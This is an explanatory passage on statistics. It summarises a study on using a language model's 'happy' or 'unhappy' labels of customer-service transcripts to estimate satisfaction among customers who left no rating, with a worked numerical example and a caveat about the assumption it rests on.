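An inaccurate model can still help fill in missing data under the right assumption. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) considers companies whose customers often leave no rating. The companies still have transcripts of these customers' conversations, which a language model can read to estimate how satisfied each customer was.

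Suppose 70 of 100 customers leave a rating, and 42 of them are satisfied. As in the earlier survey, the share of all customers who are satisfied is between 42 and 72 percent. A model labels every conversation "happy" or "unhappy". Among customers who left a rating, the label is "happy" for 80 percent of the satisfied ones and 20 percent of the dissatisfied ones. Among the 30 who left none, the label is "happy" for half.

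The key assumption is that, among customers who are equally satisfied, the model's label is unrelated to whether they left a rating. The model then has the same error rates for both groups. If v is the share of the silent customers who are satisfied,

0.8v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.5,

so v = 0.5. That makes 15 more satisfied customers, and the overall share is 57 percent. The quantity is now identified, although the model mislabels one customer in five. If the model labelled half of each group "happy" regardless of satisfaction, the equation would become 0.5 = 0.5 and the original bounds would remain.

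When ratings run from one to five, a happy-or-unhappy label usually provides too few equations to determine the share of silent customers at each rating. It can still rule out some combinations of shares, which narrows the bounds on the average rating. In tests that combined real customer-service conversations with partly simulated data, the model's measurements narrowed the bounds by about 89 percent.

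The result depends on the assumption about the labels. Suppose that, among equally dissatisfied customers, the more outspoken ones both complain more in the conversation and leave more ratings. The model would label the quiet customers "happy" too often, and the company would overestimate satisfaction. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong found little sign of this link in their data. A company could not check for it directly among its own customers, because it does not know how satisfied the customers who left no rating were.
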